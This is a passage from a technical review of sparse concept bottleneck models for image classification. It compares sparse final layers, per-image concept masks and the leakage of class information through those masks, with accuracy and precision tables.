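Since the old images are gone, the model generates substitutes for each old class by taking the features of the most similar new class and shifting them so that their average matches the stored average of the old class. The final layer trains on these substitutes but has to classify real images. As an explanation, Javadi and colleagues suggest that a dense layer fits the peculiarities of the substitutes too closely, and that a sparse layer is less able to do so.

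This makes CI-CBM a special case. Its λ is chosen to give 35 to 55 weights per class, which is also a fairly loose limit. The results show that sparsity can protect against flawed training data, but they are little evidence of how it affects a layer trained on real examples of every class.

### What predicts the cost

Accuracy usually drops more when there are more classes, but the relationship is loose. With the CLIP backbone, cutting the label-free model to five weights per class lowers accuracy by 1.7 points for 10 classes, 6.9 for 100, 25.6 for CUB's 200 and 11.2 for ImageNet's 1,000. CUB's drop is more than twice ImageNet's, even though CUB has a fifth of the classes. CUB's classes are all birds, so most concepts apply to dozens of them, while a concept such as "a steering wheel" rules out most ImageNet classes.

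CUB has the shortest concept list for its number of classes, which could be another reason. But LaBo has 10,000 concepts on CUB and its accuracy still drops by 20.8 points, so the main difficulty is probably that the classes are similar.

**A backbone trained on the task** reduces the accuracy loss in every available comparison. On raw features, a sparse layer with 25 to 35 weights per class loses 0.7 and 1.8 points on the two datasets whose classes the backbone had learned, and between 5.8 and 11.8 points on the other three. CUB and ImageNet allow a direct comparison for the reduction to five weights per class, because Srivastava and colleagues ran both concept models there with CLIP and with a backbone trained on the task. With the task-trained backbone, the accuracy drop is about 7 points smaller on CUB and 2 to 3 points smaller on ImageNet.

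The backbone also affects accuracy at a fixed number of weights, often by more than changing the number of weights does. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports results for the label-free model with two backbones, at 27.4 and 27.9 weights per class. On CUB, accuracy is 56.91% with one backbone and 75.44% with the other. On CIFAR-100, it is 64.62% and 81.98%. A fair comparison between papers therefore requires matching the backbone as well as the sparsity.

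At five weights per class, the choice of concept scores affects the accuracy drop more than any other factor in the data. Replacing the label-free scores with VLG-CBM's reduces the drop by about 19 points on CUB and 8 on ImageNet, with either backbone. That is roughly three times the effect of the backbone. A smaller drop does not necessarily mean the concept scores are better, because scores that contain hidden information about the class would also make the drop small.

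Changing how concept scores are computed can also improve accuracy. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) kept the backbone fixed and replaced similarity with a measure of whether the image falls under a concept in a learned hierarchy. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.5% to 72.2% when all concepts were used. With short lists of concepts, their model's accuracy is comparable to that of label-free models whose backbones were trained on 20 times as much data.

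Accuracy depends much less on the number of concepts than on their scores. When Javadi and colleagues trained CI-CBM on a random quarter of its concepts, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 65.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 48.6% to 46.5% on TinyImageNet. A longer list can also lower accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues tried leaving near-duplicates in their ImageNet list, which increased it to 6,515 concepts. Accuracy fell by about a point, even though the layer was less sparse than the others. They suspect that the solver, GLM-SAGA, found a poorer solution.

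**Overfitting of the dense layer.** Sparsity doesn't reduce accuracy when the dense layer has overfitted its training data. Oikarinen and colleagues give this explanation for CUB, where the dense layer has 42,200 weights and about 5,900 training photographs. But the two layers' accuracies, 74.25% and 74.31%, differ by less than the variation between runs. SALF-CBM uses more concepts on the same photographs, and its dense layer is 1.86 points more accurate than its sparse one. A small dataset alone is therefore not enough to predict that the sparse layer will be more accurate. How the dense layer was fitted probably matters too, since a light L2 penalty or early stopping can also limit overfitting.

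The method used to make the model sparse seems to matter little as long as the classifier can adapt. Panousis and Marcos compared several methods on CUB and a scene dataset, measuring sparsity by the share of concepts switched off. The methods had similar accuracy at similar sparsity, and all did much better than simply setting low concept scores to zero.

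## Masks that choose concepts for each image

A sparse final layer uses the same list of concepts for a class whether a bird's head is in plain view or behind a branch. A per-image mask instead selects which concept scores reach the final layer for each photograph and sets the others to zero. Masks can cut the number of concepts in use from thousands to a few dozen. In some experiments accuracy also rises, but this probably comes from extra information in the mask rather than from sparsity.

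Limiting the weights per class does little to limit how many concepts a model uses on a single photograph, as the label-free model showed. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) found the same for VLG-CBM in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*. With five weights per class, the model still used 3,019 of its 4,300 concepts on an average ImageNet photograph, and 662 of 671 on CUB.

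### A switch for every image and concept

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, object that sparse weights tie each class to the same few concepts on every image, and that somebody has to choose a sparsity threshold for each task. Their Concept Discovery Models keep a dense final layer and add an on-off switch for each concept. The model sets the switches anew for every image:

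1. CLIP turns the image into a vector, the image embedding, and scores it on each concept by comparing this vector with the concept's text vector.
2. A second linear layer takes the same image embedding and outputs one number per concept.
3. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns each number into the probability that the concept is on.
4. The model draws a 1 (on) or a 0 (off) for each concept with that probability.
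5. The final layer adds up switch × concept score × weight over all concepts to get each class score.

The second layer is needed because switches stored for each training image would be useless on new images. With the 1,024-entry embedding from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, this layer needs about 216,000 weights to set the switches for CUB's 211 concepts, five times as many as the final layer has.

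### What it costs to turn a concept on

Cross-entropy alone gives the model no reason to keep switches off. Panousis and colleagues therefore set a prior, an assumption about how often a concept is on before the model has seen any data, and penalize every switch that departs from it. Each switch follows a Bernoulli distribution, like a coin with a given probability of heads. The prior probability α is 0.0001, so the default for every concept is off. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For one image, the loss is

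cross-entropy + β × sum over concepts of KL(q, α)

where q is the probability that a concept is on, β is also 0.0001, and

KL(q, α) = q × ln(q/α) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − α))

For a switch at q = 0.5, this gives 0.5 × ln(5,000) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9999), or 4.26 − 0.35 = 3.91 nats. Cross-entropy with natural logarithms is also measured in nats.

| Probability that the concept is on | KL divergence, nats | Added to the loss |
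|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.00006 |
| 0.5 | 3.91 | 0.00039 |
| 0.9 | 7.96 | 0.00080 |
| 1 | 9.21 | 0.00092 |

A concept is worth turning on for certain if it lowers that image's cross-entropy by more than about 0.0009, the penalty for each concept. With 384 concepts on, the total penalty is about 0.35, roughly the cross-entropy of a prediction that gives the correct class a probability of 70%.

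The paper prints a minus sign in front of the KL term, but the sign has to be a plus, because minimizing the loss with a minus would push the switches away from the prior. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) uses the same model and prints a plus.

The mask still requires choosing α and β, although Panousis and colleagues present it as free of task-specific thresholds. In their tests on CUB, different settings left between 14% and 38% of the concepts on, or about 30 to 80 concepts, with accuracy between 79.7% and 82.2%. Raising α from 0.0001 to 0.01 halves the penalty on a switch that is certainly on, and the share of active concepts rose as expected, from 16.1% to 23.4%. Making β ten times smaller should also have left more concepts on, but the share fell slightly, from 16.1% to 14.1%, so the penalty is evidently not the only influence on how many concepts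 stay on.

### Soft switches in training, random ones in use

A switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so gradient descent can't adjust the layer behind it. During training, the model uses a continuous approximation instead:

soft switch = sigmoid((ln(q/(1 − q)) + ln(u/(1 − u))) / 0.1)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. The divisor, called the temperature, pushes the result close to 0 or 1. Suppose "yellow head" has q = 0.8, so the first logarithm is 1.39. If u is 0.3, the second logarithm is −0.85 and the soft switch is 0.995. If u is 0.1, the second logarithm is −2.20 and the soft switch is 0.0003. The soft switch is above one half whenever u is above 0.2, which happens in 80% of draws, matching q.

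The formula in the paper has ln(q) where an implementation needs ln(q/(1 − q)). With ln(q), even a concept with a probability of 1 would be on in only half of the draws.

When the trained model classifies a new image, it randomly sets each concept's mask value to exactly 0 or 1, so two runs on the same image can produce different explanations. If 20 concepts each have a probability of 0.5, the chance that two runs select the same set is about one in a million. Later work avoids this by turning on every concept whose probability is above a fixed threshold.

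### Accuracy with and without the mask

Panousis and colleagues used the label-free concept lists and tested CLIP with a ResNet-50 and with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They report the share of concepts that are on, and the table shows the equivalent average number per image.

| Dataset | Concepts | ResNet-50, no mask → mask | Concepts on | ViT-B/16, no mask → mask | Concepts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
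| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 81.90% → 86.50% | 3 | 94.45% → 95.30% | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 63.40% → 67.60% | 77 | 79.00% → 80.50% | 28 |
| CUB | 211 | 64.70% → 72.26% | 45 | 75.10% → 79.50% | 28 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 52.90% → 52.70% | 182 | 54.40% → 52.58% | 176 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 71.20% → 72.20% | 384 | 77.90% → 79.30% | 314 |

The mask raises accuracy on every dataset except Places365. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, it leaves 8.53% of the concepts active, or about 384 per image. The final layer is dense, so all of these contribute to every class score, whereas the label-free model uses about 35 concepts per class and over 4,000 across all classes.

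### Where the extra accuracy comes from

In a Concept Discovery Model, the image affects the prediction through both the concept scores and the switches. Panousis and colleagues call the embedding "a separate source of information" about which concepts are present. The switches can similarly carry information about the class.

If CLIP gave every bird photograph a score of 0.2 on every concept, the scores would hold no information. The mask could still turn on only "yellow head" for one species and only "red shoulder patch" for another, and the final layer could name the right species every time. Real scores are closer to this than they might seem, because the model's formulas use CLIP's similarities without standardizing them. In the blackbird example, the raw scores for "yellow head" averaged 0.210 with a standard deviation of 0.020, so turning off an average score sets it to zero, a change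 of more than ten standard deviations.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a simple case of this. The label is the sum of two independent features, so predicting it should take both. But a mask can hide 62.5% of the values and still allow 100% accuracy. If each feature is either 1 or 2, for example, this mask would do it:

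| First feature | Second feature | Label | What the mask leaves visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | first feature = 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | second feature = 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | first feature = 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | nothing |

A mask can encode the label by showing each pattern of concepts for only one label, which lets the classifier predict the label from the pattern alone. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that, in a broad class of cases, some pairs of mask and classifier that use such a code reach a lower training loss than the pair the designer intended, so training can favor them.

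The accuracy gains in the table fit this explanation. With the ResNet-50, the mask adds 4.2 to 7.6 points on the three datasets with fewer concepts than the embedding has entries. On these datasets, the concept scores can't contain everything in the embedding, so the mask has the most to add. On Places365 and ImageNet, where concepts outnumber embedding entries, accuracy changes by −0.2 and +1.0 points. However, the first three datasets are also the smallest, and turning off concepts might help there by reducing overfitting.

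Oikarinen and colleagues report that a dense layer directly on the same CLIP backbone reaches 88.80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.10% on CIFAR-100. The mask closes about two-thirds of the gap between the unmasked concept model and this layer, as one would expect if it restored information from the embedding. But the unmasked model may also be a weak baseline. With the same backbone and concept list, the label-free model's dense layer reached 87.50% on CIFAR-10, so raw CLIP similarities may be difficult inputs to train on.

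A comparison by Panousis and Marcos comes closer to isolating the effect of the mask. They used CUB's 312 human-labeled attributes as concepts, with a larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14). Keeping the 32 highest CLIP scores on each image gave 43.2% accuracy, while a Bernoulli mask computed from the embedding gave 76.4% with only about 14 concepts on. Part of this gap may come from the top-32 rule being a poor way to select concepts, since some concepts have high raw similarities on almost every photograph and would almost always be selected.

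That problem should be smaller for their other set of scores, which came from an attribute predictor trained on the human labels. Keeping nearly all of these scores gave 81.1% accuracy. A Bernoulli mask with about 11 concepts on lowered that to 77.5%, while keeping only the 16 highest scores lowered it to 47.8%.

Willi and colleagues report an extreme case with a model that decides whether a photograph is real or AI-generated. They measured its mean average precision, a ranking score for which guessing would give about 0.5. At β = 0.0001, the model scored 0.88 with an average of 13.7 concepts on. At β = 0.01, it still scored 0.84 with an average of 0.2 concepts on, and its largest weight had grown from 13 to 51. Real photographs make up a fifth of the test images, so an average of 0.2 would fit a model that turns on one concept for each real photograph and none for the AI-generated ones.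 Whether any concept was on would then be enough to determine the prediction. Willi and colleagues warn against using the number of active concepts to measure how complex an explanation is.

Class information can enter even more directly if the concepts are class names. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) uses one set of switches for the whole image and another for each patch. The whole-image concepts can be ImageNet class names such as "Arctic Fox", and their switches determine which detailed attributes the model may use in the patches. A switch for "Arctic Fox" that depends on the image embedding is nearly an Arctic fox classifier.

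A direct test would set all concept scores to the same value and measure how accurate the switches are alone. Panousis and colleagues don't report such a test for the Concept Discovery Models. The existing results suggest that much of the gain comes from the embedding, but they can't show exactly how much.

### Gates that depend only on the concept scores

Schrodi and colleagues use a mask that has no access to the embedding except through the concept scores. Their concepts are unnamed directions in the backbone's features, which an algorithm finds without labels, and people interpret them by looking at the image regions that match them best. Each concept has an adjustable offset because typical scores differ between concepts. Schrodi and colleagues tried three gates:

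- **ReLU** subtracts the offset from the score and sets negative results to zero. With an offset of 0.30, a score of 0.35 becomes 0.05.
- **JumpReLU** leaves a score unchanged if it is above the offset and sets it to zero otherwise. The score of 0.35 stays at 0.35.
- **TopK** subtracts the offsets and keeps only the k highest results.

The first two need a penalty to keep scores at zero, but TopK doesn't because k directly limits how many scores are nonzero. A final layer with an elastic net penalty follows the gate, so the model limits both the concepts per image and the weights per class.

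In early experiments, the models relied too heavily on a single concept, so Schrodi and colleagues added concept dropout, which sets a random 10% or 20% of the concept scores to zero at each training step. Because any concept may be missing, the final layer learns to base its decisions on several. Concept dropout also sometimes improved accuracy.

The table compares these gates with the Bernoulli mask on the same concepts, and with two models that have only sparse weights. Each cell gives the accuracy, followed by the average number of active concepts per image.

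| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 79.80% / 3,000 | 75.15% / 200 | 52.41% / 1,825 |
| ReLU gate | 79.07% / 48 | 74.61% / 61 | 50.86% / 162 |
| JumpReLU gate | 79.49% / 43 | 74.57% / 62 | 51.24% / 166 |
| TopK gate | 79.32% / 42 | 74.96% / 64 | 51.20% / 162 |
| Bernoulli mask | 77.42% / 1,996 | 74.93% / 200 | 50.91% / 899 |
| Label-free | 78.09% / 4,238 | 74.38% / 212 | 50.67% / 1,820 |
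| VLG-CBM, 5 weights per class | 78.78% / 3,019 | 75.44% / 662 | 51.67% / 1,383 |

The three gates lower accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points on ImageNet and CUB and by 1.2 to 1.6 on Places365. They never raise it. This is probably a fair estimate of the cost of per-image sparsity when the mask adds no information of its own. (The lower figure of 21 active concepts on ImageNet comes from an earlier version of the paper, which had only the ReLU gate.)

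The Bernoulli mask doesn't raise accuracy here either, and it keeps two-thirds of the concepts active on ImageNet and all of them on CUB. The backbones in this comparison had been trained on the same classes, so the concept scores may already have contained most of the information the mask could add. It is harder to explain why so many concepts stay active, but the cause may be a different kind of concept score or penalty settings that don't suit these scores.

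Going from 3,000 active concepts to 42 also shortens the explanation of the predicted class, but by much less. Schrodi and colleagues counted how many concepts cover 95% of the absolute contributions to that class. On ImageNet, the number fell from 8.8 without a mask to 5.0 with the TopK gate, and on Places365 it fell from 46 to 25. On CUB it hardly changed (5.8 to 5.3). The sparse weights had already removed most concepts from any single class, so the mask mainly helps readers compare several classes.

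Some models need no separate mask because their concept scores are already sparse, with most scores exactly zero on any given image. SpLiCE writes CLIP's image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word vectors and uses the weights as concept scores. DN-CBM gets its scores from a sparse autoencoder, then names each entry after the word with the closest vector.

### Other kinds of switches

Panousis and Marcos compared the Bernoulli mask with two other masks that also use the image embedding. In the simplest, each switch is the output of a sigmoid, and the penalty is proportional to the sum of all switches. This is an L1 penalty, but unlike an L1 penalty on weights, it doesn't give exact zeros, because a sigmoid never reaches zero. The sigmoid also flattens out as it approaches zero, so the penalty has less and less effect. This mask therefore needs a threshold afterwards to determine which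 concepts count as on.

Hard Concrete gates do reach exact zeros. Louizos, Welling and Kingma developed them in 2018 for pruning neural networks. The gate starts with the same soft switch as the Bernoulli mask, stretches its range from between 0 and 1 to between −0.1 and 1.1, and then cuts off everything outside 0 and 1:

gate = min(1, max(0, 1.2 × soft switch − 0.1))

A soft switch of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, one of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1, and one of 0.50 stays at 0.50. Any soft switch below about 0.083 becomes exactly 0.

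The penalty is proportional to the expected number of nonzero gates. Researchers call this an L0 penalty because it depends on how many gates are open, not on how far they are open. The Bernoulli penalty is similar in practice. With a prior of 0.0001, it is almost exactly 9.21 times the probability that a switch is on, minus up to 0.69 when the switch's state is uncertain.

*Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2024) uses the Gumbel-Softmax instead. Independent Bernoulli switches can turn on any number of concepts at once, whereas a softmax gives the concepts shares that sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Dividing the softmax's inputs by a low temperature moves more of the total to the largest share. If three concepts have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the first gets 0.999 at a temperature of 0.1. During training, random Gumbel noise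 can give any concept the largest share, with a probability equal to its share at a temperature of 1.

Semenov and colleagues insert an extra linear layer between CLIP's similarities and the final layer and train it with a loss that contains a Gumbel-Softmax. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, the model reached 80.02% accuracy on CUB, compared with 67.04% for a similar loss without the Gumbel noise and 74.91% for an L1 penalty on the extra layer's weights. On ImageNet, the three versions scored between 70.2% and 71.6%, while a linear layer directly on CLIP reached 83.90%.

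These figures give little information about sparsity, though. In the printed formulas, the Gumbel-Softmax appears only in the training loss. When the model classifies an image, it applies two linear layers in a row, and nothing sets a score to zero. A later test by Panousis and Marcos on CUB's attributes fits this reading. Accuracy was 63.7% at a low threshold, where only 1% of the concepts counted as inactive, and fell to 24.9% at a threshold that turned off 93% of them. The attribute list differs from the one the model was designed for, but a truly sparse model shouldn't lose this much accuracy. Semenov and colleagues also say they didn't try a sparse final layer.

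### Are the chosen concepts really in the image?

Because the three masks have similar accuracy at equal sparsity, Panousis and Marcos also measured precision, the share of active concepts that human annotators had marked as present in the photograph. This required datasets with such labels, so they used CUB, which has 312 attributes, and SUN, which has about 14,000 scene photographs, 102 attributes and 700 classes.

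Their Clarity score combines three numbers between 0 and 1, namely accuracy, precision and sparsity (the share of concepts that are off):

Clarity = 3 / (1/accuracy + 1/precision + 1/sparsity)

Clarity is the harmonic mean of accuracy, precision and sparsity, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce the ordinary average. A model with an accuracy of 0.764, a precision of 0.182 and a sparsity of 0.956 has a Clarity of 0.38, while the ordinary average is 0.63. In the user study, participants trusted explanations more when Clarity was higher.

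For each method, Panousis and Marcos trained the mask, froze it, and retrained the final layer at many thresholds. They report results at the threshold with the highest Clarity, so the number of active concepts differs between the rows below. All results use ViT-L/14.

| Concept scores | Mask | CUB accuracy | Concepts on | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 68.8% | 8 | 17.5% | 0.37 |
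| CLIP | Hard Concrete | 83.2% | 51 | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Attribute predictor | L1 | 77.3% | 18 | 47.4% | 0.67 |
| Attribute predictor | Hard Concrete | 80.0% | 49 | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| Attribute predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

| Concept scores | Mask | SUN accuracy | Concepts on | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 60.2% | 21 | 15.2% | 0.32 |
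| CLIP | Hard Concrete | 65.1% | 45 | 10.4% | 0.23 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 62.0% | 29 | 13.1% | 0.28 |
| Attribute predictor | L1 | 57.3% | 18 | 23.2% | 0.41 |
| Attribute predictor | Hard Concrete | 59.7% | 20 | 27.0% | 0.45 |
| Attribute predictor | Bernoulli | 56.4% | 13 | 34.5% | 0.51 |

The most accurate model on CUB combines CLIP scores with a Hard Concrete mask, and about 85% of the concepts it uses are wrong. In one example, annotators had marked 34 attributes for a photograph of a Cactus Wren. The model turned on 27 concepts, of which 2 were correct. Picking 27 attributes at random would get about 3 right.

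The choice of mask matters less than the source of the concept scores. Replacing CLIP's scores with the attribute predictor's roughly doubles or triples precision on CUB, while accuracy changes by less than 10 points. This may be because the predictor's score for an absent attribute is close to zero, so turning that attribute on has little effect and turning on one that is present helps more. CLIP's similarity is about the same size whether or not the attribute is there, so an absent attribute can encode the class just as well as a present one. CLIP was barely better than chance at detecting CUB's attributes.

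The Bernoulli mask tends to have slightly higher precision than the other masks at the same sparsity, though the L1 mask did better on SUN with CLIP scores. Panousis and Marcos don't name a best mask, and they note that other settings could change the ranking.

They ran other models on the same CUB attributes. For models with sparse weights, they counted a concept as active if the absolute value of its contribution to the predicted class was above a threshold.

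| Model | CUB accuracy | Concepts on | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute predictor, low scores set to zero | 61.7% | 20 | 65.3% | 0.63 |
| Label-free | 70.1% | 12 | 16.9% | 0.35 |
| Post-hoc | 55.5% | 52 | 10.9% | 0.25 |
| Gumbel-Softmax layer | 34.2% | 51 | 10.0% | 0.21 |

The label-free model is close to the Bernoulli mask on CLIP scores, with a similar number of concepts and a precision only 1.3 points lower. This precision may understate its performance, because the count uses absolute contributions and so treats a correct negative reason such as "NOT yellow head" as an error.

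Setting the predictor's low scores to zero gives the highest precision, but accuracy is 16 points lower than with the Bernoulli mask. Access to the embedding helps the mask select concepts that identify the species, but fewer of these concepts are present in the photograph.

Clarity depends only slightly on how many concepts an explanation uses, because sparsity is the share of the whole concept list that is inactive. If the L1 mask on CLIP scores activated 51 concepts instead of 8, with the same accuracy and precision, its Clarity would fall by less than 0.01. On a list as long as ImageNet's, an explanation with 384 active concepts would still have a sparsity of 0.91.

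### Different seeds, different concepts

Training starts from random numbers, so the resulting model can depend on the random seed. Panousis and Marcos trained the Bernoulli mask on CLIP scores with five seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 to 0.6 points for accuracy and less than one point for precision. Models with the same average accuracy and precision can still choose different concepts.

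Willi and colleagues compared the 30 top-ranked concepts of models that differed only in their seed. The average Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appear in either list, was about 0.24, so two lists shared about 12 of their 30 concepts. Two random lists would share about 5 if the concepts came from the shorter of the two vocabularies, which has 168 entries. Detection performance and the average number of active concepts barely changed between seeds.

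An ordinary linear detector on CLIP's features was far more stable. Over five training runs, its weights pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.989 out of 1. So the instability seems to come from the choice among overlapping concepts, much as the lasso selects arbitrarily between near-duplicates. Willi and colleagues therefore interpret only groups of related concepts that recur across runs, such as processing artifacts or signs of a polished photograph.

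## Changing the concept scores to suit a sparse layer

Penalties and masks determine which concept scores the final layer uses but leave the scores unchanged. Several newer methods change the scores themselves, so that five or ten hold the information that used to require thirty. In one of the best results, a method uses five features per class on ImageNet and loses no accuracy. But the computation removed from the final layer has to happen elsewhere, often in a part of the model that is harder to interpret.

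### Retraining the backbone under a fixed layer

Take 5, by Norrenbrock and colleagues, works with the backbone's own unnamed features. It aims for a model with 50 features in total and about five per class, and gets there in four steps:

1. Train the backbone and a dense layer, with an extra loss term that rewards diverse features.
2. Select 50 of the 2,048 features with the group-penalty version of GLM-SAGA described earlier.
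3. Fit a regularization path on those 50 and take a layer with at most five nonzero weights per class on average.
4. Freeze that layer and go on training the backbone beneath it.

The last step, called finetuning, is the main difference from the sparse layers of Wong and colleagues, who left the features unchanged. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50, first with all 2,048 features available and then with 50. Every layer except the dense one has at most five weights per class.

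| Dataset | Dense | All features, before finetuning | After | 50 features, before finetuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 86.6% | 84.0% | 86.5% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Aircraft models | 91.4% | 90.7% | 91.1% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| Car models | 93.6% | 92.1% | 93.3% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| NABirds (555 classes) | 84.4% | 81.0% | 84.0% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 62.2% | 76.7% | 44.8% | 72.8% |

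On ImageNet, finetuning recovers 14.5 points of accuracy with all features and 28 points with 50 features. The sparse model is then slightly more accurate than the dense one, but the comparison favors it because only its backbone got the extra training.

The diversity term encourages a class's features to respond to different parts of the image. Overlap hardly matters in a dense layer, but if a class has only five features and two respond to the same patch of the bird, one of them is nearly wasted. For each position in the image, the term takes the value of the strongest feature there, then adds up these maxima. Suppose two equally important features each spread a total of 1 over four positions. If both put 0.97 on the first position and 0.01 on each of the others, the sum is 1.00. If the second feature puts its 0.97 on a different position, the sum is 1.96. Training pushes this sum up, counting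 a feature more if it is strongly active and has a large weight for the predicted class.

On CUB, the term left the dense layer's accuracy at 86.6% but raised the sparse layer's from 81.8% to 84.0% before finetuning. With 50 features and finetuning, the gain shrank to 0.6 points, so finetuning alone can make up for much of the redundancy.

The limit of 50 features also helps by making species share features. With 200 species and five weights each, a feature serves 20 species on average, so it can't simply detect one of them. Without the limit, Norrenbrock and colleagues still found many class-specific features. Sharing features also made training more stable with another backbone, DenseNet121. On NABirds, finetuning with all features lowered DenseNet121's accuracy from 72.8% to 64.6%, while finetuning with 50 raised it from 71.0% to 80.5%.

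The features start without names. To name them on CUB, Norrenbrock and colleagues compared each feature's average on photographs with and without an attribute, and divided the difference by the feature's range. Some features matched a color or a needle-shaped bill, and others matched none of the attributes. For the aircraft, they looked at example images and concluded that one feature responds to planes with four engines.

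The loss of accuracy almost disappears, but much of the problem moves to the backbone, because finetuning can change a feature to suit the fixed layer without keeping it recognizable to a person. Someone still has to work out what each of the explanation's five or so features means.

Two later models from the same group simplify the weights. Q-SENN (2024) allows only three relations between a feature and a class: positive, negative or none. This spares readers from comparing weights such as 0.31 and 0.47, and it pushes the features to behave more like yes-or-no attributes. QPM (2025) replaces the penalized fit with a discrete quadratic program that chooses the features and assigns a few, typically five, to each class. Every assigned feature counts equally, so two similar species differ only in which features they are assigned. Both models mainly make classes easier to compare, since Take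 5 had already closed most of the accuracy gap. Their features also start out unnamed.

### Concepts taken from the backbone, then named

The backbone may have learned nothing about the concepts that GPT-3 suggests for the label-free model, and some of them aren't even visible. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found suggestions such as "warm to the touch". Their own model, M-CBM, starts from what the backbone already distinguishes:

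1. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts in the backbone's features. Its ImageNet dictionary has 8,192 entries, and entries that are almost never active get dropped.
2. For each remaining entry, the multimodal language model GPT-4.1 sees ten images that activate it and ten that don't, and proposes a name. Class names are forbidden.
3. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images per concept, marking the concept as present or absent.
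4. A new concept layer learns to predict these labels from the backbone's features, and GLM-SAGA fits the sparse final layer.

De Santis and colleagues train the concept scores on labels. Using the autoencoder's entries directly would be simpler, but they decided against it because an entry's name is only a guess at what the entry responds to. Training on labels makes the score match the named concept more closely, at least as GPT-4.1 applies the name.

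The next table compares accuracy at matched sparsity. NCC = 5, which counts contributions, is a slightly looser limit than five weights per class (NEC = 5).

| Model | Limit | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | none | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | NCC = 5 | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| M-CBM | NEC = 5 | 72.54% | 69.38% | 71.23% |
| VLG-CBM, labels independent of class | NCC = 5 | 69.12% | 64.55% | not run |
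| Label-free | NCC = 5 | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | NCC = 5 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |

With five weights per class, M-CBM is 4.1 points less accurate than the original network on CUB, 4.9 on ImageNet and 10.0 on ISIC2018. The label-free model is much further behind, even under the looser limit. The original VLG-CBM is more accurate than M-CBM on CUB and ImageNet, but its labels depend on the class. DN-CBM only works with CLIP, so its figures partly reflect a different backbone.

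M-CBM's concepts also seem easier to learn. De Santis and colleagues measured how well each model's scores rank test images with a concept above those without it, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On CUB, M-CBM averaged 90% and the VLG-CBM variant 62%. The comparison probably favors M-CBM, because half of its labeled images strongly activate the autoencoder entry, and the backbone's features separate those images well by construction.

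De Santis and colleagues showed how much of the accuracy depends on the labeler by replacing GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, and also swapping the small model that merges similar names.

| Labeler | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet | ImageNet concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% | 2,648 |
| InternVL3.5 | 71.40% | 67.33% | 56.76% | 1,768 |

With the same backbone and solver, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 15 points, to below the label-free model's. InternVL3.5 gave more generic names, so more concepts merged, and its labels were harder to predict. Accuracy fell less on CUB, but De Santis and colleagues suspect this is because CUB needs less information to separate its classes, so leaked class information can make up for poor concepts.

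M-CBM therefore reduces the accuracy lost to sparsity by putting a lot of work into labeling. The work isn't very expensive, as naming and labeling the ImageNet concepts cost a little over $400, or 16 cents per concept. But the labels are rough, partly because GPT-4.1 labels 25 images at a time in a grid to save money. On CUB, its labels agreed with the human labels 69.5% of the time. Labeling one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the labeling bill for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels, since a single non-expert labeled each CUB attribute and "red belly" is easily confused with "rufous belly".

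### Scores from cones in hyperbolic space

Uyterlinde and colleagues keep the usual GPT-generated concept names but change the formula for the score. CLIP's similarity is symmetric between image and concept, but the relation it measures isn't. For example, every photograph of a Persian cat shows an animal, but most photographs of animals don't show a Persian cat.

Their model, HypCBM, uses HyCoCLIP, a relative of CLIP whose vectors lie in hyperbolic space. In such a space, the available room grows exponentially with distance from the center, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. General concepts lie near the center and specific ones farther out. Each concept has a cone that opens outward, and images that show the concept should fall inside it. The cone's half-width and the concept score are

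half-width = arcsin(0.08 / (√0.1 × norm of the concept's vector))

score = max(0, η − angle / half-width)

where the angle measures how far the image lies from the cone's axis, and η sets how strict the test is.

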